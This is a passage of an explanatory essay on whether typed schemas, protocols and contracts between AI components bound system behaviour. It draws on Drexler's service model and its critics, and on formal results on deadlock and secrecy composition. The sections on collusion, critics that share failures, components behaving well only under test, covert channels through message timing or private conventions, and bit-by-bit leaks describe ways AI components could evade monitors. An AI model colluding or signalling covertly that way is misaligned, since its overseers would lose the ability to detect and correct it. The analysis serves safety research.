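# Do structured interfaces between AI components limit the behaviour of the whole system?

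## What are structured interfaces and emergent behaviour?

Many AI systems consist of several parts that send each other messages. In a car, a vision module sends the positions of nearby vehicles to a steering module. In an office, one language model may read incoming email and assign tasks to others. A structured interface restricts what the parts may send each other, in what form and in what order. The designers specify these rules, and software rejects any message that breaks them. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole system that is not in any part's specification and does not appear when the parts are tested separately. It is hard to say in general how far structured interfaces prevent emergent behaviour, partly because "structured" covers restrictions of very different strength.

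A component is a part of the system that receives inputs and sends outputs. It can be as simple as a pricing formula, but many components in recent systems are agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as things that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do next. It describes a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that writes the model's prompts, processes its answers and calls outside tools. A message is one unit of what a component sends. An interface is the boundary where the message arrives, together with any rules that apply there. Ordinary code, in the harness or in the receiving program, enforces those rules.

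### From free text to contracts

Suppose ten shops order stock from one warehouse, and each shop has a program that places its orders. The loosest interface accepts any text. A program might write that its shop is nearly out of milk and could use about forty boxes, or more if the truck has room. A human clerk can handle this order, and a language model usually can too, but no software checks the message. "About forty" may be read as 40 or 45, and the program could also send a complaint, a false alarm or a request to ignore the other nine shops.

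A schema narrows this down. It lists the fields of a message and gives each a type, the set of values the field may take. In JSON Schema, a common notation for such lists, the order message could look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "item": { "enum": ["apples", "bread", "butter", "eggs",
                       "flour", "milk", "rice", "sugar"] },
    "quantity": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100 }
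  },
  "required": ["item", "quantity"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Orders for 101 boxes or for cheese now fail. Without the last line of the schema, a shop's program could add a field called "note" containing a page of prose, and the message would still pass.

An order for 40 boxes of milk passes the schema check whether or not the shop needs milk, because the check doesn't include what is in the storeroom. The order also passes if the shop counts in bottles and the warehouse counts in boxes, and no check on the message alone can catch that mismatch. The schema also doesn't cover how an order affects the warehouse, where 100 boxes might be a tiny part of the stock or all of it.

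A protocol adds rules about who may send which message, and when. For example, each shop may order milk once a day. The shop sends an order, the warehouse accepts or refuses it, and the shop may cancel only before the truck leaves. To enforce these rules, the software has to keep a record of what has already happened, because a well-formed cancellation can still come too late. For some protocols, designers can also prove, for instance, that two components never end up waiting for each other forever. But the protocol doesn't govern what happens in the storeroom, so a shop that orders 100 boxes every morning and throws most of them away is still following it.

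The strictest restriction in common use is the contract, which states what a component guarantees about its outputs, given what it may assume about its inputs. The shop's program might guarantee that its order never exceeds the free shelf space, provided that the stock count it receives is correct. An order for 80 boxes from a shop with room for 40 then breaks the contract, although it passes the schema and follows the protocol. The warehouse might guarantee delivery the next morning, provided that the day's orders total no more than 500 boxes. Contracts can cover the meaning of a field (this field counts boxes) and a message's effects on the receiver, but only the effects that someone wrote down. They also take more work to check, since the checker needs the shelf-space figure as well as the message. The guarantee also depends on the assumption being true. If the stock counter is broken,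 the program can satisfy its contract and still order more milk than the shop can hold.

A message is valid if it passes every check its interface has, whether or not its content is true. How much we can infer from a message's validity depends on those checks.

### How agents' messages look today

Typed messages between agents predate language models. In the 1990s, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) labelled each message with an act such as "ask-if" or "tell". *A Proposal for a new KQML Specification* (Labrou and Finin, 1997) required the message's content to be a valid expression in a formal language named in the message. The later standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002) had thirteen message fields, but only the type of act was mandatory. It left the receiver to interpret the content and warned that sender and receiver might interpret the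 same expression differently.

Language models made it possible to drop most of that apparatus, and many designers did. In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe natural language as the default medium between agents in current frameworks. People can easily read and supervise it, and it lets agents handle requests nobody foresaw. But they argue that it is also ambiguous, and that meaning gradually drifts as messages pass back and forth. In their view, two newer standards that put structure around natural language still depend on it. Both standards have had major revisions since the paper appeared, but they still use free text.

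One of the two is the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which language models call tools such as a weather service or a database. When its maintainers released the current version on 28 July 2026, they counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires every tool to have an input schema and the server that runs the tool to validate all inputs. A tool may also have an output schema, in which case the server must return data that conform to it, but the receiving side only "should" check that they do.

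The reply has one field for typed data and another for unstructured content, including ordinary text. The output schema governs only the typed field. Servers have a general duty to sanitise what they send, but that is much vaguer than a type. The typed field can also hold prose. In the standard's weather example, the temperature is a number but "conditions" is a string, so it accepts any sentence as well as "Partly cloudy". The example also omits the line that forbids extra fields.

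The other standard, Agent2Agent, covers the case where one agent delegates work to another. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026. As Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains in a guide for developers, a message consists of parts, and each part holds text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. The milk order could therefore travel in either of two forms, here in the notation of *a2a-protocol-types 0.5.0*, a code library for the standard:

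```
{ "data": { "item": "milk", "quantity": 40 } }
{ "text": "forty boxes of milk, please" }
```

Both are well-formed parts. The sample client in Ghumare's guide uses the second option, asking for a driving route in a plain English sentence.

Agent2Agent is strict about the order of events. A task is always in one of nine states, and illegal moves, such as cancelling a completed task or sending a new message to one that has ended, produce named errors. The Model Context Protocol has become less strict. Its July release removed the opening handshake and the session, so each request stands alone and any copy of a server can answer it. If a tool needs to connect an order with its later cancellation, it issues an identifier, which the language model has to carry from one call to the next and the protocol treats as "an ordinary string". The warehouse's own code then has to enforce the rule that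 nobody may cancel after dispatch. There are good engineering reasons for the change, but it means that a system can use a widely adopted "protocol" that provides almost no rules about who may send what, and when.

Structured interfaces also leave a gap where the model receives a tool's result. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which the model writes a tool call as a typed object, the surrounding software executes it, and the result goes back to the model as text. The model reads even a carefully checked field in the same stream as the rest of its input.

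### Emergent behaviour and component failure

Say each of the ten shops sells 50 boxes of milk a day and orders 50, and the warehouse has 500. Then supply drops to 400 boxes a day. The warehouse divides them in proportion to the orders, so each shop receives 40. Every shop's program follows the same reasonable-looking rule. If an order brings in too little, the program multiplies it by the number of boxes needed, divides by the number received, and rounds up. Since each shop needed 50 boxes and received 40, all ten programs now order 63. Each shop still receives only 40, so the orders climb to 79, then 99, then 100, the maximum the schema allows. The shops now order 1,000 boxes a day in total, while their customers want 500.

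Every message in this story is valid, and every program follows its specification. Testing one program by itself, with the other nine shops' orders fixed at 50 boxes, shows nothing wrong either. Its order settles at 65 boxes, which brings in the 50 it needs. The runaway is emergent because it appears only when all ten programs adjust at once.

By contrast, a program with a bug might send 90 whenever it should send 9. The message is just as valid and can do just as much damage, but testing that one program reveals the fault, so it is an ordinary component failure, even if the damage spreads to other components. The distinction depends on where the cause is and whether separate tests could have found it. This makes "emergent" depend on what people have written down. If the warehouse's engineers add the runaway to their specification as a known effect of shortages, it is no longer emergent on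 this definition, even though the milk orders are just as large.

Emergent behaviour need not be harmful. Bădică and colleagues mention studies in which groups of language-model agents, playing a coordination game, settled on shared names for things through interaction, without a central coordinator or a programmed rule. Such behaviour might be desirable in a cooperative system.

### Three meanings of "bound"

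People who say that structure "bounds" a system's behaviour can mean quite different things, as the milk orders show.

They may mean that structure excludes an outcome. The schema excludes any order for 101 boxes, and it does so without any knowledge of how the shops' programs work. But this excludes only a message, and people usually worry about something else, such as a shop with 300 boxes it cannot sell, which could result from three orders of 100. Error handling can even help produce such an outcome. In the Model Context Protocol, an out-of-range value comes back to the model as a readable error so that the model can correct the value and try again. If an agent tried to order 150 boxes and got an error stating the limit, it could send one order for 100 and another for 50.

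They may mean that structure limits the size of an outcome. Here that limit depends on the protocol as well as the schema. With at most 100 boxes per order, one milk order per shop per day and ten shops, the daily total cannot exceed 1,000. This limit held in the runaway, and without it the orders would have kept growing, but it did not stop them from doubling. A limit like this is useful only if the worst case it permits is tolerable, so a ceiling of 1,000 boxes does little to protect a warehouse that can go bankrupt at 800.

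Or they may mean that structure makes the system predictable. Someone who knows only the schema and the protocol can predict only that the total will lie between 0 and 1,000. They could not predict the climb from 50 to 100 without also knowing the programs' ordering rule and how the warehouse shares out a shortage, and neither is in the interface. If language models replace the simple rule, even the designers may not be able to write down how the programs decide what to order.

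There is a further quantity that an interface can limit, namely how much information passes through it. Information theory measures this as channel capacity, the most information a message can carry. A field with $k$ possible values carries at most

$$\log_2 k \text{ bits.}$$

The quantity field has 101 possible values, so it carries at most $\log_2 101 \approx 6.7$ bits. The eight items and 101 quantities allow 808 valid orders, or about 9.7 bits. A free-text field of 200 characters, using the 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard, can carry about 1,300 bits. Replacing the text with the schema therefore reduces the channel's capacity by a factor of more than a hundred.

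The figure covers only the fields. The permitted channel is any message or action that the interface allows and through which one component can affect another, so it also includes timing. If a shop may send its order in any of the 24 hours of the day, the choice of hour can carry up to 4.6 more bits. Ten orders can carry about 97 bits, enough to spell a twelve-character word at the usual eight bits per character. The formula measures how many different messages a receiver could tell apart, not what they mean, so it can't show whether "37" means 37 boxes or something else that the components have come to use it for by a convention of their own.

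## Who argues that structure limits behaviour, and what do critics answer?

The fullest case for building AI from separate, restricted parts comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to be closer to a market for services than to the common picture of a single agent, far more capable than humans, that makes and carries out its own plans. One system would translate, another would design spacecraft, and others would look for faults in the designs. Each would do a bounded task with limited time and computing power. Together they could do anything a general agent could, including develop new services.

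Drexler's idea of structure is looser than a schema. His components have separate tasks, separate inputs and identifiable connections, but he says little about message formats. He does give a type for machine translation, a function from strings to strings, but it permits any text. He credits the translator's predictable behaviour to its training for one task.

### Testing parts and withholding information

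Much of Drexler's case rests on ordinary engineering. Developers build large systems by combining smaller ones, so a self-driving car that talks to its passengers already contains separate components for vision, planning and speech. In his view, nobody has to cut a unified mind into pieces. Developers can test each component in several settings and reuse the ones that work. He also gives a reason specific to AI. A component that predicts what people would approve of is easier to test alone than inside an agent with its own goals, because such an agent may have a reason to deceive its testers.

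Testing by parts also saves a lot of work. In the milk example, engineers who test how the warehouse handles one shop's order at a time have 1,010 cases to check, 101 for each of the ten shops. The ten orders can combine in $101^{10}$ ways, or about $10^{20}$. The runaway orders, however, were among the combinations that engineers miss when they test each shop separately. Drexler wants tests of the whole system as well as its parts, but with so many combinations, testers can check only a sample.

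His argument about information is stricter. "A component cannot transfer information that it does not have", he writes, however the components encode their messages. Information theory has a theorem to this effect, the data processing inequality. Let $X$ be a secret, $Y$ everything a component has received, in training and in use, and $Z$ what it sends. If $X$ can affect $Z$ only through $Y$, then

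$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. If $Y$ reveals nothing about the secret, the right-hand side is zero and no clever code can get the secret out.

This guarantee holds however intelligent the component is, which is rare in this field. But it only covers information. A shop's ordering program can't leak home addresses it never received, but it can still order too much milk. Designers also have to know what the component has received, which is hard when its training data include a large part of the public web. Drexler notes that a capable system can, within limits, infer some of what its designers withheld.

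He also suggests monitoring which services a system calls on. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food. If it requested help making neurotoxins that can be delivered in food, that could trigger a warning, even if nobody understood how the system worked internally.

### Why Drexler expects collusion to fail

One worry about very capable components is that they might cooperate against the people who use them. For example, one system could propose a harmful plan, and the systems that should criticise it could withhold their criticism. Drexler replies that such collusion is fragile and lists the conditions that help or hinder it.

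| Conditions that help collusion | Conditions that hinder it |
|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector can ruin it |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | Single decisions, mostly unobserved |
| Everyone knows that these conditions hold | Actors lack common knowledge of their situation |

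Designers have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions that hinder collusion. They can use several different systems to propose answers to a question, and different critics to look for mistakes. They can also have each system start every problem without memory of the last one, and give it only the information its task requires.

Adding critics helps only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose each critic has a 20% chance of exposing a deceptive answer. If ten critics decide independently, the chance that all of them let it pass is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. With twenty, it is about 1%. But if the ten critics are copies of one model and all make the same choice, the chance is still 80%.

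Drexler's argument covers systems that answer questions, but pricing programs in a small market are quite different. They may be few and similar, and they act every day and can observe each other's actions. His list gives no reason to expect collusion among them to be fragile.

### Drexler's caveat and the turn to language models

Drexler accepts that structured systems can still behave unexpectedly. Stable components can be combined into mechanisms of any generality, so some combinations may cause harm that nobody predicted. He warns that connected services might start to act like an agent with aims their designers never intended, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He calls for research on how to design stable and transparent systems, and for research on agents to help designers recognise dangerous combinations. But he argues that avoiding bad combinations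 of stable parts should be easier than controlling a single agent that rewrites itself and may be working against its makers.

Drexler had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model proved able to translate, write code and answer medical questions. By 2023 he accepted that this had significantly weakened, though not defeated, his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. He still held that a general model can fill a narrow role.

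Drexler's later "open agency" model reflects this. In outline, people give a goal, a budget and other limits to models that generate plans. Other models compare and criticise the plans, and people choose one with their help. Different agents then carry out the plan in small steps, each with its own schedule and budget, while separate systems monitor the results and the plan remains open to revision. Drexler intends this for large tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug. For playing a board game or driving a car, he thinks a single agent may be fine.

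The model describes roles, but "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so a single very capable AI could fill every role. In *Role Architectures*, Drexler proposes giving language models specific roles with "designated inputs and action spaces", which comes much closer to a structured interface. This proposal also makes the interface more important than it was in 2019. A translation program can't plan a factory whatever the interface permits, but a general model in the role of translator might be able to, so restricting its behaviour depends more on the limits on its inputs and actions.

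Yet in online comments, Drexler sees a strong case for letting models that are developing and testing proposals exchange messages people can't read, since natural language is too limited for much design work. Other models might be able to explain those messages, but he thinks it unwise to rely on that. He would check proposals later, when they become plans that other components have to carry out and poorly explained ones can be rejected.

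### What the critics answer

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the idea with Drexler several times, agrees with him about emergent behaviour. Summarising the model in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) gives safety researchers the job of finding out which combinations of designs, tasks and selection pressures lead to risky behaviour. He also thinks a superintelligent collection of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent.

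His main objection is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. He expects interfaces that people specify, or even understand, to be less competitive than those that systems learn for themselves. As evidence, he cites end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system at once and let it form its own internal representations. In 2019, this was already outperforming hand-designed approaches on many tasks. He adds that if learned modules with unknown functions counted as services, the lobes of the human brain would too, and that wouldn't make a brain safe.

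Both men have been partly right so far. Developers train language models end to end, as Ngo expected, but they still connect the models through schemas and ordinary language. Ngo's argument implies that developers could switch to learned connections as soon as those work clearly better.

Ngo also doubts that people will stay involved. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's advice, the company has little reason to keep the executive. It may then combine its AI services into one system with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

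Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that dividing a system into services doesn't remove the difficulty of making a generally intelligent system do what its developers intend. He argues that if none of the services is generally intelligent, they are too weak to help much, and if one is, the developers still have to solve that problem for it. Soares wrote this as a dialogue with an imaginary Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting Drexler's actual views.

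Drexler replies that Soares has confused two arguments. The case against collusion, he says, is that collusion among very intelligent systems is fragile under conditions that designers can easily create. That case never depended on limiting the components' intelligence. This answers the charge that the services must be weak, but it means that a component may well be generally intelligent and that the arrangement has to work anyway. The arrangement could also fail without collusion, if one planner proposed something harmful that every honest critic failed to recognise.

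The reply also depends on the components being different enough. A forum comment, *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, points out that copies of ChatGPT share their memories, in the sense that an upgrade reaches all of them. Its writer expects that if the model ever became deceptive, the copies would have basically the same values whatever their prompts. Drexler, however, thinks that deliberate diversity "can almost guarantee" that AI systems fail to align with each other. He also says that anyone who dismisses promising approaches because of collusion needs something like a theorem. That demand seems reasonable, but it applies to his near-guarantee too. People can measure whether different prompts are enough or whether the AI critics need different training.

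Another of Soares's objections concerns interfaces. He understands Drexler to be hoping for a language in which separate components can express enough to help people but not enough to be dangerous. Soares expects unrestricted systems to become dangerous before people using the restricted ones can do anything about it, though he doesn't argue that such a language is impossible. Drexler answers that focused systems could do the engineering and planning for strong defences first, so that later and more dangerous agents would have little effect.

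Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had already asked in 2019 where the time for those preparations would come from. If planning is available as a service, someone could connect a planner to a program that executes plans, give it access to the internet and have something close to a general agent almost at once. The interface between the two parts would give people a good place to inspect each plan, but a developer in a hurry could skip that step and train the planner to write for machines only.

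Justin Bullock, who suggested that open agencies could learn from research on human bureaucracies, pointed to a 2021 essay by Andrew Critch that places the problem outside any one organisation. Critch describes companies that gradually automate their management and trade more and more with each other. Competition favours the companies that produce fastest, and eventually they use up resources that people need to survive. No single company or AI system controls this process, and if one company stopped, a competitor would take over its role. This could happen even if every message between the companies were a well-formed order or invoice. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but it describes a kind of failure that inspecting each company's components would miss.

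Later work has taken up the problem Drexler left open. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by the agents' incentives. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that are supposed to compete may collude. The report also discusses "emergent agency", in which a group of systems has goals or abilities that its members lack. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, also from 2025, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues consider that general intelligence may first appear in a group of narrower agents. This is close to Drexler's forecast, but they aim to make the group itself safe. They propose controlled markets for agents, with audits, reputations and human oversight. These are also forms of structure, but they govern conduct across the whole market, and a message schema would be a small part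 of them.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Both sides often discuss whether structure "works", which combines at least three separate claims: that structure makes testing possible, that narrow channels hinder collusion, and that typed composition prevents surprises. Someone can accept one and reject the others.

Drexler holds that structure makes testing possible, and Ngo mostly disputes whether developers will pay for it. Drexler's claim would gain support if separate tests of the components predicted how often the assembled system fails, including on tasks the testers hadn't prepared for. It would also gain support if investigators could usually trace a failure to one component and repair it without causing new faults. Systems whose parts pass every test but fail together would count against it, as would components that behave well only when they detect a test.

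The claim that narrow channels hinder collusion goes beyond Drexler's list, which concerns the number of actors, their diversity and what they can observe. An experimenter could test the claim by giving the same models the same task and incentives while reducing the number of bits per message. If joint deception became rarer, that would support the claim. Varying the number of rounds or the models' training would show whether Drexler's own conditions matter more. Collusion through a field with only a few possible values would be evidence against the claim. Programs that see only each other's prices are a particularly hard case, because they have no messages to restrict.

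Drexler doesn't claim that typed composition prevents surprises, and his caveat about connected services implies that it can't always do so. The milk orders refute the general claim, since every order was valid. A weaker version could still be true for particular properties, such as a limit on the day's total or a guarantee that two components never wait for each other forever. The best support for it would be a proof that the property follows from the interface's rules, and evidence that real components satisfy the proof's assumptions. If the property failed in a running system even though every message was valid and every assumption held, the proof would be wrong. A more common problem may be harm that nobody had written a property to rule out.

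## What do types, protocols and contracts guarantee?

Engineers can prove some facts about a team of language models without knowing what the models will say. For example, they can prove that the team never deadlocks, meaning that its agents never get stuck waiting for messages from each other. Deadlocks are easy to cause by mistake. If two models are supposed to swap opinions, and both of their programs wait to receive an opinion before sending one, neither program ever sends anything. Tests can miss deadlocks because some occur only when messages arrive in an unusual order.

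### One chart, many programs

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) rules out deadlocks by having designers describe the whole exchange once and using software to derive each agent's program from that description. The description builds on the message sequence chart, a standard telecommunications diagram with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message. A chart shows a single run, so the paper adds choices and loops to cover every permitted run.

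Each choice or loop has an owner, the one agent that decides which way it goes. Language model calls, tool calls and human decisions all appear as actions with typed inputs and outputs. The proof doesn't depend on what happens inside an action.

In the main example, a user sends a patient's notes and a possible diagnosis, such as sepsis, to two language models, LLM1 and LLM2. Each model assesses the notes independently. LLM2 then sends its verdict to LLM1, and ordinary code on LLM1's side checks whether the two verdicts agree. If they don't, and rounds remain, the models exchange verdicts and reasons and reconsider, and the code compares the verdicts again. LLM1 controls this loop and, at the end, sends the user the agreed verdict, or "unknown" if there is none.

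To produce each agent's program, the software goes through the description and keeps only what concerns that agent, a step known as projection. A message from LLM1 to LLM2 becomes a "send" in LLM1's program and a "receive" in LLM2's. An action stays only with the agent that performs it. LLM2's program comes out roughly like this:

```
receive notes and diagnosis from User
assess the notes
send verdict to LLM1
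while LLM1 signals "continue":
    receive verdict and reason from LLM1
    send verdict and reason to LLM1
    reconsider
    send verdict to LLM1
```

Projection, not the designer, added the signal in the fourth line. Only LLM1 checks whether the verdicts agree, so LLM2 needs the signal to determine whether to wait for another round or stop. Projection makes the owner of every choice or loop send each decision to the other agents involved. These signals have their own type, which ordinary messages can't use, so no agent can treat a model's answer as a signal.

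Bollig and colleagues prove that the derived programs have a way to finish from any point they reach. Part of the reason is that every "send" has a matching "receive", because both come from the same line of the description. The harder part of the proof deals with agents that move at different speeds, where one agent may have started on the next part of the workflow while another is still busy with the previous one. It shows that the slower agents can always complete the earlier part without conflicting with what the faster ones have done. Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, has verified the results.

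The theorem guarantees only that the system has a way to finish. If a model never returns an answer, the other agents may wait forever, and the paper leaves timeouts to future work. The theorem also assumes that every loop ends. In the diagnosis protocol, that depends on the code that counts the rounds, which the theorem doesn't cover. Even if the protocol finishes, the two models may agree on the wrong diagnosis.

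Even so, the result is unusually robust for this field. The proof would still apply if a hospital replaced both models, as long as the new ones return values of the declared types. It also applies to workflows that a language model writes while the system is running, because the software checks each workflow's syntax and types before projecting it.

Waites (2026), in *A Typed Language for Agent Coordination*, presents a language called "plumbing" for specifying the connections between agents. Each agent has typed input and output streams. The designer connects the agents, and a compiler rejects any connection whose types don't match. Built-in operations can copy, discard or merge streams, and one waits for a value from each of two streams and pairs them. A group of connected agents has typed inputs and outputs of its own, so a designer can test the group and then reuse it as a single part.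 The compiler also checks for deadlocks, though only "within limits".

Waites gives the example of a team that writes a cover letter for a job application. A composer drafts the letter, a checker compares it with the applicant's documents, and a critic scores how persuasive it is. If the checker rejects the draft or the critic scores it below 85, their comments go back to the composer. The critic should judge the letter without seeing the applicant's documents, and Waites points out that the wiring ensures this without relying on an instruction in a prompt.

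That is true of the documents themselves, but the checker's verdict includes a free-text comment, and in the program as written the critic receives the whole verdict. If the checker quotes the applicant's CV in its comment, the critic receives the quoted text without any type error. Sending the critic only the draft would prevent this. The types also can't ensure that the loop ends, since the critic may never give a score of 85. Waites acknowledges this kind of limit in another example, where a judge adjusts the randomness of two debating agents to help them converge. He describes whether that works as a research question.

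### When contracts combine

Deadlock freedom places few limits on the content of messages. Contracts can restrict content further, but many of the assumptions in a component's contract are about other components. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) gives conditions under which the components' guarantees together imply a guarantee for the whole system.

For two components, let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be what they assume and $M_1$ and $M_2$ what they guarantee. Let $E$ be what the whole system assumes about the outside world. The engineer first has to show that

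$$E \wedge M_2 \Rightarrow E_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad E \wedge M_1 \Rightarrow E_2,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\Rightarrow$ means "implies". In other words, each component's assumption must follow from the other's guarantee and the facts about the outside world. If each component also fulfils its own contract, the rule concludes that $M_1$ and $M_2$ both hold whenever $E$ does. The same rule works for any number of components.

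This check can find mistakes before a system runs. In the milk example, the warehouse's contract assumes that the day's orders total at most 500 boxes, but the interface guarantees only that they total at most 1,000, so the check fails. A limit of 50 boxes per shop would fix the mismatch. It would also have stopped the runaway orders, although the warehouse still couldn't have delivered 500 boxes on a day when it had only 400.

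Sometimes each component's assumption is the other's guarantee. Suppose a shop never orders more than 50 boxes as long as the warehouse has never delivered more than 50, and the warehouse never delivers more than 50 as long as the shop has never ordered more than 50. According to the rule, neither will ever exceed 50 if both keep their contracts. This reasoning is valid, although it looks circular. If either of them ever exceeded 50, there would have to be a first time, and whoever did it would have broken its own contract, because the other hadn't exceeded 50 before then.

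The same reasoning fails when "eventually" replaces "never" in the contracts. The shop will eventually order if the warehouse eventually delivers, and the warehouse will eventually deliver if the shop eventually orders. If each program waits for the other to act, nothing ever happens. Yet neither has broken its contract, because neither's assumption came true, so there is no first broken promise to identify. Abadi and Lamport make the same point with two components that send each other the numbers 1 and 2.

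The difference is between safety and liveness. A safety property says that some bad event never occurs in a run, such as an order for more than 50 boxes. Any violation happens at a definite moment. A liveness property says that some good event eventually occurs, and it could still occur however long we have waited. Abadi and Lamport prove that the rule is sound if the components' assumptions are all safety properties, even if the guarantees include liveness. Adding a deadline often turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The warehouse delivers by eight in the morning if the shop ordered the day before" is a safety property, because at one minute past eight we know whether the warehouse has failed.

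The argument about the first time also depends on timing. If the shop and the warehouse could both exceed 50 at the same instant, each could blame the other. For this reason, *A Logical View of Composition*, which restates the rule in formal logic, requires the two guarantees to belong to separate processes. Reading a contract as "if the assumption holds, so does the guarantee" creates another loophole, because a shop that orders 90 boxes on Monday is excused if the warehouse delivers too many on Tuesday. Abadi and Lamport's *Conjoining Specifications* closes this loophole by requiring the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption.

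Assuming something about the outside world doesn't enforce it. The designer of a keyboard program may assume that nobody presses two keys at once, but the program can't control the user's fingers. *Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) points out that no system behaves as intended if its environment is hostile enough. Similarly, the contract for an agent that reads email may assume that no email contains hidden instructions, but it can't prevent someone from sending one. Some designers therefore put typed barriers between the agent and the text.

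A more basic problem is that the rule requires every component to fulfil its contract, and nobody can currently prove that a large language model will always do so. For some properties, ordinary code can provide the guarantee instead. A few lines of code can reject every order above 50 boxes, whatever model wrote the order. Bollig and colleagues suggest deriving monitors of this kind from their workflows. But a monitor can only check what it can compute. It can't tell whether a diagnosis is right, and it can't force a model to produce a good answer.

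Lamport came to doubt that proving a system's properties part by part is usually worth the effort. He subtitled his paper *Composition* "A Way to Make Proofs Harder" and headed one section "Why Bother?". A team that has the whole design may do better to analyse the system directly. This isn't possible when the agents belong to different companies, which may be willing to share a contract but not the design behind it.

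### Contracts about order

Many interface errors concern the order of events. *Interface automata*, by de Alfaro and Henzinger, describes each component with a state diagram showing the calls it accepts in each state and the calls it makes. The lecture slides *Interface-based Design 3* give the example of a file that a program must open before reading and close afterwards. A client that opens the file twice in a row is incompatible with this interface, although each of its calls has the right type. A tool can detect this by comparing the two diagrams. By contrast, Agent2Agent's named errors, such as the one for cancelling a completed task, appear only after an agent has made the illegal request.

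Interface automata use an unusually optimistic definition of compatibility, under which two components are compatible if they can work together in at least one environment. An example from Henzinger's slides *Interface-based Design 4* has a component that sends a message over an unreliable line. If transmission fails, the component tries once more, and after a second failure it reports "fail". Its client can handle "ok" but not "fail". A strict check would reject this pair because an error is possible. De Alfaro and Henzinger's method accepts it and works out what the environment must guarantee to avoid the error, namely that transmission of the same message never fails twice.

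The pair then has its own interface, which includes this requirement as an assumption. This helps an engineer who can choose a reliable line. But "compatible" therefore doesn't mean "safe in every environment", and someone who reads only the verdict could miss a condition that neither component had stated.

### Two safe programs that leak a secret

Unlike the properties discussed so far, secrecy concerns more than a single run. Its standard definition, noninterference, requires that secret inputs do not affect public outputs. A program that adds one to a public number satisfies it, whatever secrets it also receives. *Noninterference*, in the textbook Software Foundations, explains that a program can even use a secret in its calculation, as long as changing the secret does not change the public result.

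For programs that make random choices, a common version is generalized noninterference. It requires that for any two possible runs, there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public events of the other. An outsider who sees the public events then can't rule out any secret input.

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) shows that a system built by connecting components that each satisfy such a definition may not satisfy it.

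Suppose a hospital has two programs. The records program stores a secret bit, which is 1 if a certain patient has sepsis and 0 otherwise. The display program controls a public screen. It picks a random bit and sends it to the records program over a confidential line. The records program flips this random bit if the patient has sepsis, leaves it unchanged otherwise, and sends it back. The display program compares the reply with its original bit and shows 0 if they match and 1 if they differ.

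| Random bit | Patient has sepsis | Reply | Public screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | yes | 0 | 1 |

The screen shows the diagnosis every time, yet each program passes when tested alone. The records program has no public output, so it can't violate the definition. The display program receives one confidential input, the reply. Whether a tester fixes that reply at 0 or at 1, the screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on the random bit, so nobody watching the screen could tell which reply the program had received.

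Every message in the example is a single bit of the correct type, sent in the correct order. The reply looks harmless even to an auditor who reads it, because by itself it is a random bit. It reveals the diagnosis only to someone who also knows the bit the display program picked. If the programs repeated the exchange for other facts about the patient, they could publish a medical record one bit at a time.

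The leak depends on messages going both ways. The records program must see the random bit before it replies, and the display program must then use that reply. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no such feedback, and gave a method for composing components safely when there is. One-way chains are therefore much easier to reason about than two-way exchanges. But many teams of language models, including the pair in the diagnosis protocol, are built around two-way exchanges.

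Designers can choose a stricter definition of security, under which secure components always form a secure system. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, proposed one called restrictiveness. The display program would fail it, because once the program has picked its random bit, the next confidential input decides what the public sees. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving*, recommends a simpler alternative called separability, which requires that any possible secret history can occur alongside any possible public one. Separability also holds when components are connected in a feedback loop, but it suits only systems in which public events never influence secret ones. That would exclude an assistant that takes a question from a public website and looks up the answer in private files.

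Some definitions from after the 1980s have the same problem. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found that two programs can each satisfy a form of noninterference and still form an insecure system when they run in parallel. Practical tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce this form.

### Why secrecy behaves differently

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general explanation. They represent a system as the set $T$ of all its possible runs. An ordinary property, such as "no order exceeds 50 boxes", is a set $P$ of acceptable runs. The system satisfies the property if every one of its runs is acceptable, or $T \subseteq P$. It follows that removing runs can do no harm:

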